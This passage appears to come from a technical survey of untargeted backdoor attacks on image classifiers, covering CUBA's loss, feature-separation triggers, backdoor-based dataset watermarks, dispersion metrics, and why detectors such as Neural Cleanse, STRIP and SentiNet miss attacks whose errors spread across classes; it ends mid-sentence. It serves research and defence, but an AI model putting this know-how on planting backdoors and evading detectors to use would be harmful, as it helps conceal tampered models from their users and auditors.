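Wu and Zhang's attack, CUBA, changes this loss in two ways. It also requires full control of training, and a second network again generates a faint trigger for each image. The first change inverts the label. An ordinary label is a list with a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class, and CUBA swaps the ones and zeros. The second change rescales the logits to a fixed length before computing the loss:

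$$L_{\text{CUBA}}=-\sum_{k\neq y}\log\frac{e^{\tilde{z}_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{\tilde{z}_j/T}},\qquad \tilde{z}=\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert_2+\epsilon}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how sharply the probabilities differ, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training adds this loss to the ordinary loss on clean images and to a penalty for visible triggers. The narrow-range version includes only a few chosen wrong classes in the sum.

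Without a bound, a network can increase a small lead's effect on the loss by scaling up all its logits, as doubling them did for the toy stop sign. With rescaling, doubling the logits leaves the loss the same, so the network can't lower its loss by making them larger.

Fixing the length also limits how far apart the logits can be. With ten classes and a temperature of 1, no class can have a probability above 24% in this loss. The loss is lowest when each of the nine wrong classes has a probability of 10.7% and the true class has 3.7%. A lower temperature loosens the limit, so bounding the logits spreads the probabilities only if the temperature isn't too low. At 0.1, a single class could again have a probability over 99.9%.

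The inverted label may matter as much as the rescaling. Even without rescaling, it pushes each wrong class up when its probability is below $1/(K-1)$ and down when it is above. In the toy example, "warning" would get a stronger upward push than "speed limit", the reverse of the simpler loss's effect. Wu and Zhang stress the need to prevent overconfidence, but they report no experiment that uses only one of the two changes, so we don't know how much each contributes.

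The full-range version succeeded on 99.79% of triggered CIFAR-10 images. Its clean accuracy was 93.49%, compared with 93.91% for a clean model. On handwritten digits, road signs and a 100-class photograph set, it succeeded at least 98.8% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.4 points. CUBA can exceed the 90% success rate expected from uniformly random labels because its loss makes the true class less likely than the others.

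Nearly equal class probabilities on each image don't guarantee that predictions will vary across images. The classifier still outputs the class with the highest logit, however small the margin. If the same wrong class were slightly ahead on every image, all the images would get the same prediction.

### Marking a dataset to prove ownership

Li and colleagues designed both of their data-only methods as watermarks, which let a dataset owner test whether someone has trained a model on the data without permission. The owner only needs to query the suspect model and see its output probabilities.

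The owner picks $n$ images that the model classifies correctly and submits each one with and without the trigger. For image $i$, let $d_i$ be the drop in the probability of the true class when the trigger is added. A paired t-test then checks whether the average drop $\bar{d}$ exceeds a margin $\tau$:

$$t=\frac{\bar{d}-\tau}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the drops. Comparing each image with its own triggered version removes differences in difficulty between images. A large $t$ gives a small p-value, the probability of seeing drops at least this large if the true average drop were only $\tau$. Li and colleagues used a margin of 0.25, with 100 images for CIFAR-10 and 30 for the ImageNet subset.

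| Labels in the mark | Dataset | Drop, trained on marked data | Drop, same model with a different trigger | Drop, trained on unmarked data | p-value, marked data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | CIFAR-10 | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.00 | $10^{-36}$ |
| Random | ImageNet subset | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.02 | $10^{-10}$ |
| Correct | CIFAR-10 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.02 | $10^{-14}$ |
| Correct | ImageNet subset | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.003 |

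In every control case, with a different trigger or an unmarked model, the p-value was above 0.95. But the result depends on the margin. For the correct-label mark on CIFAR-10, lowering the margin to 0.1 gave a p-value of 0.005 even with the wrong trigger, so someone who had never marked the dataset could have passed the ownership test. A larger margin prevents such false claims but makes the test more likely to miss real copying, so the owner ought to fix the margin before testing.

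### Is the mark harmless?

Researchers have used "harmless" in different senses. *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking* (2022), which describes the targeted predecessor of this test, requires only that the watermark not reduce accuracy on clean data by much. Li and colleagues mean that nobody can use the trigger to choose the model's answer.

The main objection came a year later in *Domain Watermark*, which shares three authors with the watermark paper. Guo and colleagues argue that no backdoor mark can be harmless, because the ownership test works only if the model makes mistakes. They define a mark's "harmful degree" as the share of test images that the marked model gets wrong. On CIFAR-10, this was 0.85 for the random-label mark and 0.89 for the correct-label mark.

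A targeted *BadNets* mark scored 1.00, not much worse. The measure counts errors but does not account for how hard they are to predict. Still, the objection is sound, since a wrong answer harms a model's user whether or not an attacker chose it.

Guo and colleagues also propose an alternative, which alters the dataset so that models trained on it correctly classify certain distorted images that other models usually get wrong. On CIFAR-10, a marked model classified 90.45% of these images correctly, compared with 13% for an ordinary model, and the ownership test gave a p-value of $10^{-54}$. On the harder Tiny-ImageNet dataset, the figures were 58.06% and 6%. An owner can therefore mark a dataset by giving models trained on it an ability instead of a flaw. Later work has generally agreed with this criticism of backdoor marks: *HoneyImage* (2025) rates them "Poor" on data integrity, and *Dataset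 Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) describes misclassification as inherent to them.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) raised a separate objection to the test's value as evidence. In *Forging the Unforgeable*, they showed that an accused company could make a counterfeit trigger that looks different from the owner's but has the same effect on the model. They forged six kinds of targeted mark, and the counterfeits passed the t-test in every experiment that used the model's probabilities. The owner can't show which trigger came first without a dated record, so the researchers suggest registering a cryptographic fingerprint of the trigger before releasing the data.

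They did not try to forge an untargeted mark, which might be easier because the counterfeit would only have to lower the model's confidence in the true class, not produce a particular wrong one. *Data Taggants* (2024) also criticises backdoor-based ownership tests for lacking robust statistics, and *Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds that researchers have not tested ownership checks rigorously enough against evasion. But the t-test is still used, for example in *X-Mark* (2026), which marks medical images.

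### Choosing between these methods and feature separation

The methods differ in the access they require and in what they train the model to do when the trigger appears.

| Method | Access | What training rewards on triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Data only | No preference between classes |
| Correct labels, altered images | Data only, with a good guess at the architecture | A low probability for the true class, and uncertainty |
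| Next-class labels in BadBone | Control of training | One fixed wrong class for each true class |
| Zero-size boxes | Data only | No detection |
| Evasion loss | Control of training | Any wrong class |
| CUBA | Control of training | All wrong classes equally, or a chosen few |
| Feature separation | Control of training | Distance from the clean features |

An attacker who can change only the data has to use random labels, altered images or zero-size boxes, and risks the victim finding the poisoned samples.

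An output loss has a clear advantage for an attacker who controls the training of a classifier. CUBA's loss, for example, increases if the true class becomes more likely, whereas a feature-separation loss may not. The size of this advantage is unknown because none of the papers on output-loss methods compares them with a feature-separation loss on the same classifier.

Feature separation is more useful when the model has no simple list of classes or when several outputs share the same features, as in the object trackers. The separation itself needs no labels, so an attacker can also use it on an image encoder without knowing its later task.

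CUBA and the evasion loss need a second network to compute a new trigger for each image, so the attacker must be able to edit the image digitally. Feature separation, by contrast, has worked with a printed square and, in simulation, with a red mug placed in front of a robot.

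## Do the errors land in arbitrary classes?

The errors of an untargeted backdoor can be "arbitrary" in two senses: the attacker did not choose the wrong class, or the wrong answers spread over many classes. The untargeted goal, $C(\tilde{x}) \neq y$, does not require the attacker to choose a class or the errors to spread. If a ten-class network misclassifies all 900 triggered photographs of cats, the attack success rate is 100% whether the network labels them all "dog" or puts 100 in each of the nine wrong classes.

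If the errors gather in one class, anyone who runs a few triggered images through the model can learn which class it is and use the backdoor for targeted attacks. Detectors that look for a target class can also find the backdoor more easily.

### Collapse into a class nobody chose

Wu and Zhang tested the evasion-loss attack of Xue and colleagues on 1,000 triggered images of class 1 from a ten-class dataset, and the network put 890 of them in class 6. An attacker who knew this could use the trigger to make the network classify 89% of class 1 images as class 6.

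Yinghao Wu worked on both papers, so the later one is less likely than usual to have reconstructed the earlier attack incorrectly. But the later paper presents CUBA as the remedy for this weakness, and the published count covers only one true class.

Wu and Zhang explain the collapse as a shortcut. The loss rewards any move away from the true class, so the network learns the easiest one, sending the images to the nearest other class. This fits the simplest such loss, which pushes hardest on the most likely wrong class. But if images go to the nearest class, different true classes should collapse into different wrong ones, perhaps cats into dogs and trucks into cars, which would resemble an unintended all-to-all backdoor. A count for class 1 alone can't show whether this happened.

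### Why feature separation could collapse too

None of the feature-separation experiments on trackers and robots counted errors by class, so the claim that errors collapse into one class is inferred from how the output layer works. Suppose the trigger adds the same displacement $d$ to the features of every image. The logits of every image then change by $Wd$. Let $k$ be the class whose logit rises most. It overtakes another class $j$ when its gain on that class, $(w_k - w_j)\cdot d$, exceeds $j$'s lead on the clean image, $z_j - z_k$. The gain is the same for every image and grows with the length of $d$, while the lead depends only on the clean image. A long enough displacement therefore sends every image to class $k$.

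For example, suppose that in the toy classifier with three weight vectors 120 degrees apart, the clean images of each class have features 4 units along that class's weight vector. The trigger adds (−10, 5.77) to the features, which changes the three logits by −10, +10 and 0.

| True class | Clean logits | Logits with the full displacement | Answer | Logits with half the displacement | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
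| 1 | 4, −2, −2 | −6, 8, −2 | Class 2 | −1, 3, −2 | Class 2 |
| 2 | −2, 4, −2 | −12, 14, −2 | Class 2 | −7, 9, −2 | Class 2 |
| 3 | −2, −2, 4 | −12, 8, 4 | Class 2 | −7, 3, 4 | Class 3 |

With half the displacement, images of class 3 are still classified correctly, because class 3 leads class 2 by 6 and class 2 gains only 5. A separation loss rewards the longer displacement, which collapses the predictions more completely into class 2. Images of class 2 are always classified correctly, so the attack success rate can't exceed two thirds if the three classes are the same size.

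The displacements don't have to be identical. In this example, each image's displacement could differ from the shared one by up to a fifth of its length (2.3 units) in any direction without changing any answer.

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single displacement can send every image in a dataset to a given class if two conditions hold. There must be more features than other classes, and the differences between that class's weight vector and the others must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the rest. A ten-class network with 512 features would normally meet both conditions, so any class could be the destination. However, the paper studies targeted backdoors, and its result doesn't show that separation training would find such a displacement.

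### Do triggers really add a shared displacement?

In targeted backdoors, the trigger often displaces the features of different images in much the same way. In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) averaged this displacement over 100 pairs of clean and triggered images, then subtracted the average from the features of triggered images. They tried this at five layers in 21 combinations of attack, dataset and network. In ten of the combinations, subtraction at the best layer brought accuracy on triggered images to within one percentage point of clean accuracy. A single average could hardly correct the predictions for so many different images unless they shared most of the displacement.

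The repair often worked less well at the last of the five layers, closest to the output. In a CIFAR-10 network with a *BadNets* backdoor, it restored accuracy to 91.7% at an earlier layer but only 78.6% at the last. This doesn't rule out collapse, because the features of a triggered cat and a triggered truck can reach the same place by different displacements, and the output layer will then assign both to the same class.

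A targeted backdoor is also trained to give one answer, which encourages the network to shift the features of all triggered images in the same direction. A separation loss does not encourage this, so the network could learn to move different images in different directions. Still, a single response to the trigger is probably easier to learn than one that depends on the rest of the image. Fu and colleagues suspected a shared direction in the *BadVLA* robot models, and the cosine-based attack on image encoders includes a term to keep triggered features from pointing the same way.

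### The nearest measurement

The closest evidence comes from universal adversarial perturbations. In *FG-UAP*, Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022) searched for a faint pattern that makes an image's last-layer features as different as possible, by cosine similarity, from those of the same image without the pattern. This is a form of feature separation in which the attacker adjusts the pattern and leaves the network's weights unchanged. The search used no labels or target class. They tested the patterns on ImageNet photographs, which have 1,000 possible labels.

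| Network | Answers changed by the pattern | Share of answers with the most common label | Share with the five most common labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 98.5% | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| ResNet152 | 95.6% | 86.4% | 93.2% |
| ResNet50 | 96.2% | 51.2% | 91.6% |
| AlexNet | 97.8% | 35.2% | 60.6% |

An even spread would give each label 0.1% of the answers. AlexNet's errors were the most varied, yet over a third of its answers were still the same label. How concentrated the answers are therefore depends heavily on the network, even when the attack succeeds about equally often.

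In all nine networks that Ye and colleagues examined, the most common label was also the one the network gave to the pattern without a photograph. The pattern seems to have outweighed the content of most images. On VGG16 this label was "brain coral". When Ye and colleagues added a term to target a chosen class, they reached brain coral 93.7% of the time and ten randomly chosen classes 73% to 84% of the time, so the untargeted search had apparently found a class that was unusually easy to reach.

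Errors can collapse into several classes instead of one. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) first reported the collapse in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, using a method that pushes images across decision boundaries and doesn't use feature distance. For each true class, they recorded the label that most of its images received. The classes fell into separate groups, each with its own dominant label. The researchers suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, which makes them easy to reach from many starting points.

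Based on these experiments, it is reasonable to expect collapse in a classifier backdoored by feature separation, especially with one fixed trigger. The experiments don't prove it, because backdoor training can also change how the network responds to the trigger, which could make the errors more varied or concentrate them even more.

### Entropy for each true class

To measure dispersion, Li and colleagues use entropy in their watermark paper. Let $P^{(j)}_k$ be the share of triggered images of true class $j$ that the network assigns to class $k$. With $n_j$ images of class $j$ out of $N$ in total, the score is

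$$D_p = \sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{n_j}{N}\,H\big(P^{(j)}\big), \qquad H(P) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}P_k\ln P_k$$

The score is 0 if all images of each true class get the same answer, and $\ln K$ if all $K$ answers are equally common. This maximum is 2.30 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 3.91 for the 50-class ImageNet subset. Raising $e$ to the power of the score gives the number of equally common answers that would produce the same entropy, which is easier to interpret.

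| Attack | CIFAR-10 score | Equivalent number of answers | ImageNet subset score | Equivalent number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets*, targeted | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| Random labels, untargeted | 2.25 | 9.5 | 2.72 | 15.1 |
| Correct labels, untargeted | 1.26 | 3.5 | 2.40 | 11.0 |
| Sleeper Agent, targeted with correct labels | 1.01 | 2.7 | 1.09 | 3.0 |

Random relabelling spreads errors almost evenly across classes on CIFAR-10, but the correct-label version does not, even though its objective rewards uncertainty. When Li and colleagues varied the trigger size, the version with the highest success rate, 98.0%, had a dispersion score of only 1.10, while one that succeeded 75.6% of the time scored 1.79.

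The training objective uses a different entropy from the one in $D_p$. Li and colleagues can't train directly on $D_p$, because it depends only on the winning class, so they raise the entropy of the predicted probabilities for each image. Suppose a network gives class 6 a probability of 11% on every image and divides the rest equally among the other nine classes. The entropy of its probabilities is 2.302, almost the maximum, but it always predicts class 6, so $D_p$ is 0. In their experiments, putting more weight on the entropy term did raise $D_p$, but this example shows that an increase isn't guaranteed.

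The score also counts correct answers and errors unrelated to the trigger, so a failed attack can look dispersed. On the ImageNet subset, Sleeper Agent scored 1.09 even though it sent only 6% of triggered images to its target class. The unpoisoned network classifies 67.3% of clean images in that subset correctly. If its errors were spread evenly over the other 49 classes, it would score about 1.9 without a backdoor. Li and colleagues acknowledge that targeted attacks with correct labels score fairly high because they fail to send every image to the target.

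The highest scores are possible only if the attack sometimes fails. If a ten-class network misclassifies every triggered image, each true class has only nine possible predictions, so the score can't exceed $\ln 9$, or about 2.20. Random relabelling exceeds this limit, at 2.25, only because the network still classifies 7.7% of the triggered images correctly.

### CUBA's dispersibility score

Wu and Zhang measure how far the distribution of wrong answers is from uniform:

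$$DS = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H}\left(p_j - \frac{1}{H}\right)^2}$$

Here $H$ is the number of permitted classes, not an entropy, and $p_j$ is the share of successful attacks that end in class $j$. The score is 1 for a perfectly even spread. If every error lands in one class, it falls only to

$$DS_{\min} = 1 - \frac{\sqrt{H-1}}{H}$$

which is 0.70 for ten classes and about 0.90 for a hundred. Wu and Zhang derive the 0.70 themselves and use it to interpret the earlier attack's score of 0.7325 as near-total collapse. They don't adjust CUBA's own scores for the floor, although it rises with the number of classes.

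The rescaled column below sets the floor to 0 and leaves the maximum at 1. The right-hand column gives the number of equally common classes that would produce the reported score if the network never predicted the others. All scores are for the full-range version of CUBA.

| Dataset | Classes | Floor | Reported score | Rescaled score | Equivalent number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 0.700 | 0.907 | 0.69 | 5.4 |
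| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.700 | 0.927 | 0.76 | 6.5 |
| German road signs | 43 | 0.849 | 0.985 | 0.90 | 30.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.901 | 0.971 | 0.70 | 10.4 |

The reported score is higher for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, but the rescaled score is lower. Errors confined to ten of the hundred classes would score 0.970, almost exactly what Wu and Zhang report. CUBA clearly avoids the collapse of the earlier attack, which has a rescaled score of 0.11, but "uniform" is too strong a description of its errors.

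No paper reports both dispersion measures for the same model, but the CIFAR-10 results allow a rough comparison. CUBA's dispersibility score of 0.927 means that its distribution over the ten classes can have an entropy of at most about 2.12, below the 2.25 for random relabelling. Random labels therefore seem to have spread the errors more evenly than CUBA's loss, which was designed to spread them. Part of the gap reflects CUBA's higher success rate, since a network that is almost always wrong places nearly all its predictions for each true class in the other nine.

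### How pooling hides a fixed mapping

A dispersion score can mislead if it pools all the true classes. Consider an all-to-all backdoor that sends each digit $y$ to $y+1$, and 9 to 0. With equal numbers of each digit, every class receives a tenth of the wrong answers. CUBA's formula then gives 1 and the entropy of the pooled answers is 2.30, both the maximum possible. But anyone who knows the true digit can predict the error exactly. If each true class is scored separately, CUBA's formula gives 0.70 and the entropy is 0, both the lowest possible.

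*Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) points out that such a backdoor amounts to $K$ separate attacks with a shared trigger, each with its own source and target class. A pooled score loses the pairing between source and target. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) uses pooled entropy to estimate, without labelled test data, how well ordinary classifiers perform. A classifier that labelled every image in a balanced test set correctly would have the maximum pooled entropy.

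As written, CUBA's score pools all true classes together, because $p_j$ has no index for the true class. Wu and Zhang applied it to a single true class when they tested the earlier attack, which avoids the problem, but they don't explain how they calculated CUBA's main results. They also plot the predicted probabilities for three triggered images of each true class, which are too few to show how the final predictions are distributed.

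If they scored each true class separately and averaged the results, the figures would look somewhat better. The true class can't receive any wrong answers, so the highest possible score with ten classes would be 0.967, and CUBA's rescaled CIFAR-10 score would rise from 0.76 to 0.85. If they pooled the classes, the score could be high even if the model mostly gave the same wrong answer for each true class. CUBA's loss discourages this, but only a count of the answers for each true class could rule it out.

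## Why do detectors that look for a target class miss these attacks?

If a backdoor sends every triggered image to one class, a defender can look for that class without knowing the trigger. Among established detectors, Neural Cleanse does this by examining the model, while STRIP and SentiNet check each input as it arrives. All three have a step that can fail when the backdoor's errors spread over many classes. They missed the untargeted attack CUBA, but its triggers are also unusually hard to find, so the lack of a target class may not be the only reason.

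### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al.) treats a backdoor as a shortcut. A small sticker is enough to make a backdoored network classify any road sign as a speed-limit sign, whereas a clean network would require large changes to the images.

The detector tries each class $t$ in turn as a possible target. It searches for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 to 1:

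$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \sum_{x} L\big(f_\theta((1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta),\, t\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term falls as more images end up in class $t$, and the right-hand term keeps the mask small. The search adjusts $\lambda$ so that more than 99% of clean images still reach class $t$. This gives the smallest trigger for each class, with size $s_t = \lVert m \rVert_1$.

The last step compares the sizes:

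$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{|s_t - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the trigger sizes from their median. The detector flags a class if its trigger is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. For example, if the median is 64 pixels and the denominator is 13, a class with a 16-pixel trigger has an index of (64 − 16) / 13 ≈ 3.7. In the original tests, all six backdoored networks had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2.

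The method assumes that one small change sends nearly all images to the same class, and that most classes have no such shortcut. The first assumption is false for a trigger that spreads its errors evenly. In a balanced ten-class test, only about 10% of triggered images would land in any given class, but the search requires 99%, so the attacker's trigger is not a solution for any class.

The trigger might still make the search easier. If it leaves the wrong classes nearly tied, a small extra change could move every image into whichever class the detector is testing. But this would shrink the reconstructed triggers for all classes, and therefore their median size, so no class would stand out.

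Wang, Yao and colleagues found that the comparison failed in a related way when they gave several classes in a 43-class road-sign network their own triggers. The outlier test became unreliable once more than eight classes had triggers. The search still recovered these triggers, and they were all smaller than the ones it found for unaffected classes, but there were too many to count as outliers.

They also propose searching separately for each pair of true class and target class, to find triggers that work only on some true classes. This worked on a digit classifier with one affected pair. It might also expose an all-to-all backdoor, which affects only 10 of the 90 pairs in a ten-class network. It would not help when errors are spread evenly across the wrong classes, because only a ninth of the images in each true class would be assigned to any particular wrong class.

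### STRIP

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) needs only the model's output probabilities. It overlays the incoming image with, say, 100 clean images, one at a time, and runs each blend through the network. A cat blended with a ship, a truck or a horse normally produces varied, uncertain predictions, but a targeted trigger usually still works after blending, so the network keeps predicting the target class with high confidence.

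The detector calculates the entropy of each prediction and averages over the $N$ blends:

$$H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(-\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{n,k}\log_2 p_{n,k}\right)$$

Here $p_{n,k}$ is the probability of class $k$ for blend $n$. The detector flags the input if $H$ is below a threshold. The defender sets this threshold using only clean images, for example so that 1% of them fall below it. For one CIFAR-10 network, the threshold was 0.28 bits.

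The table shows what would happen at that threshold if every blend produced the prediction in the left-hand column.

| Prediction for each blend | Entropy in bits | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| Target class 99.9%, the rest shared equally | 0.01 | Yes |
| Cat 60%, ship 30%, dog 10% | 1.30 | No |
| Nine wrong classes at 11.1% each | 3.17 | No |

The top row is typical of a targeted backdoor and the middle row of a clean image. The bottom row is an untargeted backdoor with exactly equal probabilities, which looks less suspicious than the clean image. With the 0.28 threshold, Gao and colleagues caught all 2,000 triggered images from a targeted backdoor in the CIFAR-10 network.

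STRIP measures how uncertain the network is about each blend of the input with another image, although it is often described as checking whether the predicted class stays constant. If a network gives class A 99% and class B 1% on one blend, and the reverse on another, the predicted class changes. Each prediction still has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so STRIP would flag the input. If the detector averaged the predictions first, it would get 50% for each class and an entropy of 1 bit. An untargeted backdoor therefore escapes the original version of STRIP only if it makes the network unsure of its predictions. Random labels and CUBA's loss both encourage this, but a loss that only pushes images away from the true class does not.

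A backdoor with high entropy can also have a target. Gao and colleagues attacked their own detector by training a targeted backdoor to give random answers on blended triggered images. It still reached its target 99.95% of the time without blending, and its triggered and clean inputs had similar entropies. (The entropies of clean images had risen above 3 bits, which would have alerted a careful defender.)

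### SentiNet

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) looks for the trigger inside the image. It computes a heat map of the regions that contributed most to the predicted class. It then removes regions that also support other likely classes, since these probably belong to ordinary objects, and treats the rest as suspect.

Next, the detector pastes this region onto clean test images and counts how many change to the suspect image's label. To help rule out errors caused only by a large region covering the object, it also pastes meaningless noise in the same place and records the network's confidence. Finally, the detector compares both results with those for regions from clean images and flags outliers. Across three kinds of attack, it caught an average of 96.2% of malicious inputs and passed 95.4% of clean ones.

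The method depends on a trigger that is small, works on many images and forces one label. Suppose it pastes an untargeted trigger onto 100 test images, ten from each of ten classes, and the network misclassifies all of them, with the errors spread evenly across the classes. Only about ten get the suspect image's label, and the published algorithm counts only those. Counting every error instead might let the method detect untargeted triggers that are small and fixed.

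The heat map can fail too, because it keeps only evidence *for* the predicted class. In the earlier example, a sticker lowers the "stop" logit from 2 to 0 and leaves the others unchanged, so the network predicts "speed limit". The sticker did not raise the "speed limit" logit, so we wouldn't expect a heat map for that class to highlight it.

### The CUBA tests

Wu and Zhang tested CUBA against all three detectors. Neural Cleanse gave an anomaly index below the threshold of 2 on handwritten digits, road signs and CIFAR-10. In the STRIP tests on CIFAR-10 and road signs, the entropies of triggered images overlapped with those of clean images or were higher. For SentiNet, the heat maps of clean and triggered images looked very similar.

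These are clear misses, but CUBA's lack of a target class may not explain all of them. Its trigger is also faint, covers the whole image, and changes from one image to the next. Wu and Zhang attribute the Neural Cleanse result to the trigger alone, the STRIP result to the missing target alone, and the SentiNet result to both.

A large trigger can defeat Neural Cleanse when the backdoor has a target. On 32-by-32-pixel images of road signs, Wang, Yao and colleagues could no longer detect a targeted backdoor when its trigger, a white square, was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the image. SentiNet also has little to cut out if the trigger is spread over the whole image.

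STRIP is less sensitive to trigger size. It perfectly separated clean images from those with a semi-transparent Hello Kitty picture covering the entire image, and it missed only 0.1% of images with a small trigger at 90% transparency. But both triggers were the same on every image, whereas CUBA computes a separate pattern for each image, and that pattern might stop working when STRIP blends in another image. The STRIP result is therefore better evidence than the Neural Cleanse result that the attack evades detection because it has no target class, but it isn't conclusive.

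To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to vary the trigger and the target independently:

| Trigger | One target class | Errors spread over classes |
|---|---|---|
| Same small patch on every image | Detected in the original tests | Tested in the watermark paper |
| Image-wide pattern computed for each image | Missing from the CUBA tests | Missed in the CUBA tests |

All four backdoors should use the same dataset and network and have similar success rates. The most useful addition to the CUBA paper would be a targeted backdoor that uses CUBA's trigger generator. If the detectors also missed that backdoor, the trigger alone would be enough to explain why they miss CUBA.

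### Keeping the trigger the same

The top row of the table is nearly complete. In their watermark paper, Li and colleagues trained a targeted *BadNets* backdoor and their random-label backdoor on CIFAR-10. Both used the same network, poisoning rate and trigger, a small black-and-white square, and differed mainly in the labels of the poisoned images.

Neural Cleanse reconstructed a pattern similar to the real square for *BadNets* but only a meaningless one for the random-label backdoor. The average STRIP entropy over 100 triggered images was 0.009 for *BadNets* and 1.54 for the random-label backdoor. Heat maps highlighted the square on most of the *BadNets* images but on only a few of the random-label ones. Both attacks used the same trigger, so this is good evidence that spreading the errors makes all three detectors less effective.

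Li and colleagues don't report anomaly indices for Neural Cleanse or the STRIP entropy of clean images, so we can't tell from their experiment how many triggered images a defender would have caught. They also describe their version of STRIP as using the entropy of the averaged prediction. This entropy is high when the predictions vary, even if the network is confident in each one, so their version favours untargeted attacks more than the original formula does.

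Li and colleagues' correct-label backdoor scored 1.20 on STRIP. The spread of its errors is a more likely reason it escapes these detectors than the one they give, which is that its triggers differ between images. The triggers differ only in the altered training images, which none of the three detectors examines. At test time, the attack uses the same fixed square as *BadNets*.

### Several fixed targets

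In a larger study, *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) varied the number of target classes while keeping the trigger the same. The trigger was a white square of 3 by 3 pixels, which they put on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. They divided the ten true classes into groups and gave each group its own target class. With ten targets, this was the usual all-to-all backdoor.

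The experiments tested six defences and averaged the results over five runs. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) relies on networks learning a backdoor faster than their main task. The Victim and the Beneficiary (V&B) uses a poisoned model to help train a clean one. IBD-PSC and SCALE-UP check whether a prediction stays the same when the defender scales the network's parameters or the input. The other two were Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning, which removes neurons. The table shows the attack success rate after each defence.

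| Target classes | No defence | ABL | V&B | IBD-PSC | SCALE-UP | Neural Cleanse | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 12.1% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 89.2% | 86.0% | 4.6% | 5.9% | 46.6% | 90.3% | 79.3% |
| 5 | 87.6% | 78.4% | 58.9% | 43.0% | 53.9% | 86.0% | 71.5% |
| 8 | 87.4% | 81.2% | 85.7% | 51.6% | 68.8% | 87.8% | 47.1% |
| 10 | 86.7% | 79.0% | 85.4% | 72.5% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 5.8% |

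Neural Cleanse removed almost the whole backdoor when there was one target class, but none of it once there was a second. We would expect this from its search, which looks for a trigger that sends nearly all images to one class. With two targets, the trigger no longer does that for either class. The trigger was the same square throughout, so the change can't be due to large or image-specific triggers.

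The other defences failed at different numbers of targets. V&B and IBD-PSC worked well against attacks with two targets, and fine-pruning worked against attacks with ten. Some results also varied widely between runs. For example, the 47.1% average for fine-pruning with eight targets has a standard deviation of 40 points.

The amount of poisoned data also matters. When Wang, Tian and colleagues poisoned only 0.2% of the images, ABL cut the attack's success rate to below 4% for two, five, eight and ten targets. Backdoors with several targets are also harder to plant at this poisoning rate. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 87.8% of the time with one target but 43.8% with ten.

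### From fixed targets to random outputs

These figures all measure how much of the backdoor survives, not how often a defender detects it. Wang, Tian and colleagues added a removal step to IBD-PSC and SCALE-UP, which are designed only to detect triggered inputs. They did not test STRIP or SentiNet.

Their backdoors also cause predictable errors, because the true class determines the wrong answer. The result for Neural Cleanse should still apply to random outputs, since the same step fails in both cases. Random outputs should be even harder to detect for the version that searches each pair of classes, because no class then has nearly all its images assigned to the same wrong class.

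The study is a weaker guide to the other defences. ABL depends on the network learning the backdoor quickly, and a network can't learn a rule that predicts random labels, so ABL would probably do no better against them. IBD-PSC and SCALE-UP depend on predictions staying the same. A fixed mapping may keep some of that stability, but when classes are nearly tied, a small disturbance could change which one the network predicts. These expectations are untested, and the percentages in the table are not estimates for random outputs.

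ABL and V&B also need the poisoned training data, so someone who downloads a model with a feature-separation backdoor couldn't use either.

### When the errors collapse

An attack without a chosen target can still send nearly all triggered images to the same class, and these detectors should then be able to find it. Neural Cleanse can search for a shortcut to that class, and SentiNet can count how often its label appears. STRIP would also work as long as the network stayed confident when the images were blended.

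Feature separation could well produce this kind of confidence. In the toy classifier where one displacement sent every image to class 2, a triggered image of class 1 had logits of −6, 8 and −2, which give a prediction entropy of less than 0.001 bits. A longer displacement would make the network even more confident, so increasing the feature distance may make the backdoor easier for STRIP to detect.

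Even a collapse may not be enough for these detectors to find the attack. If each true class collapses into a different wrong class, as may have happened in the evasion-loss attack by Xue and colleagues, the backdoor would resemble the all-to-all attack that Neural Cleanse failed to remove. The evasion-loss attack also computes a faint trigger for each image, which could hide even a single target class.

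None of these experiments tested the three detectors on a classifier backdoored by feature separation. A fair test would use a small fixed trigger and count the wrong answers for each true class, to show whether a detector missed the backdoor because of the trigger or because of the spread of errors.

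## Which defences can detect an untargeted backdoor?

Feature separation tends to make triggered inputs outliers in feature space, and a defender can look for outliers without knowing which wrong answers the backdoor produces. The method depends on whether the defender has the training data, sees inputs at run time or has only the model.

### Scoring an input by its features

The defender runs trusted clean images through the network. For each class $c$, they calculate the average feature vector $\mu_c$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The distance of a new image $x$ from that class is

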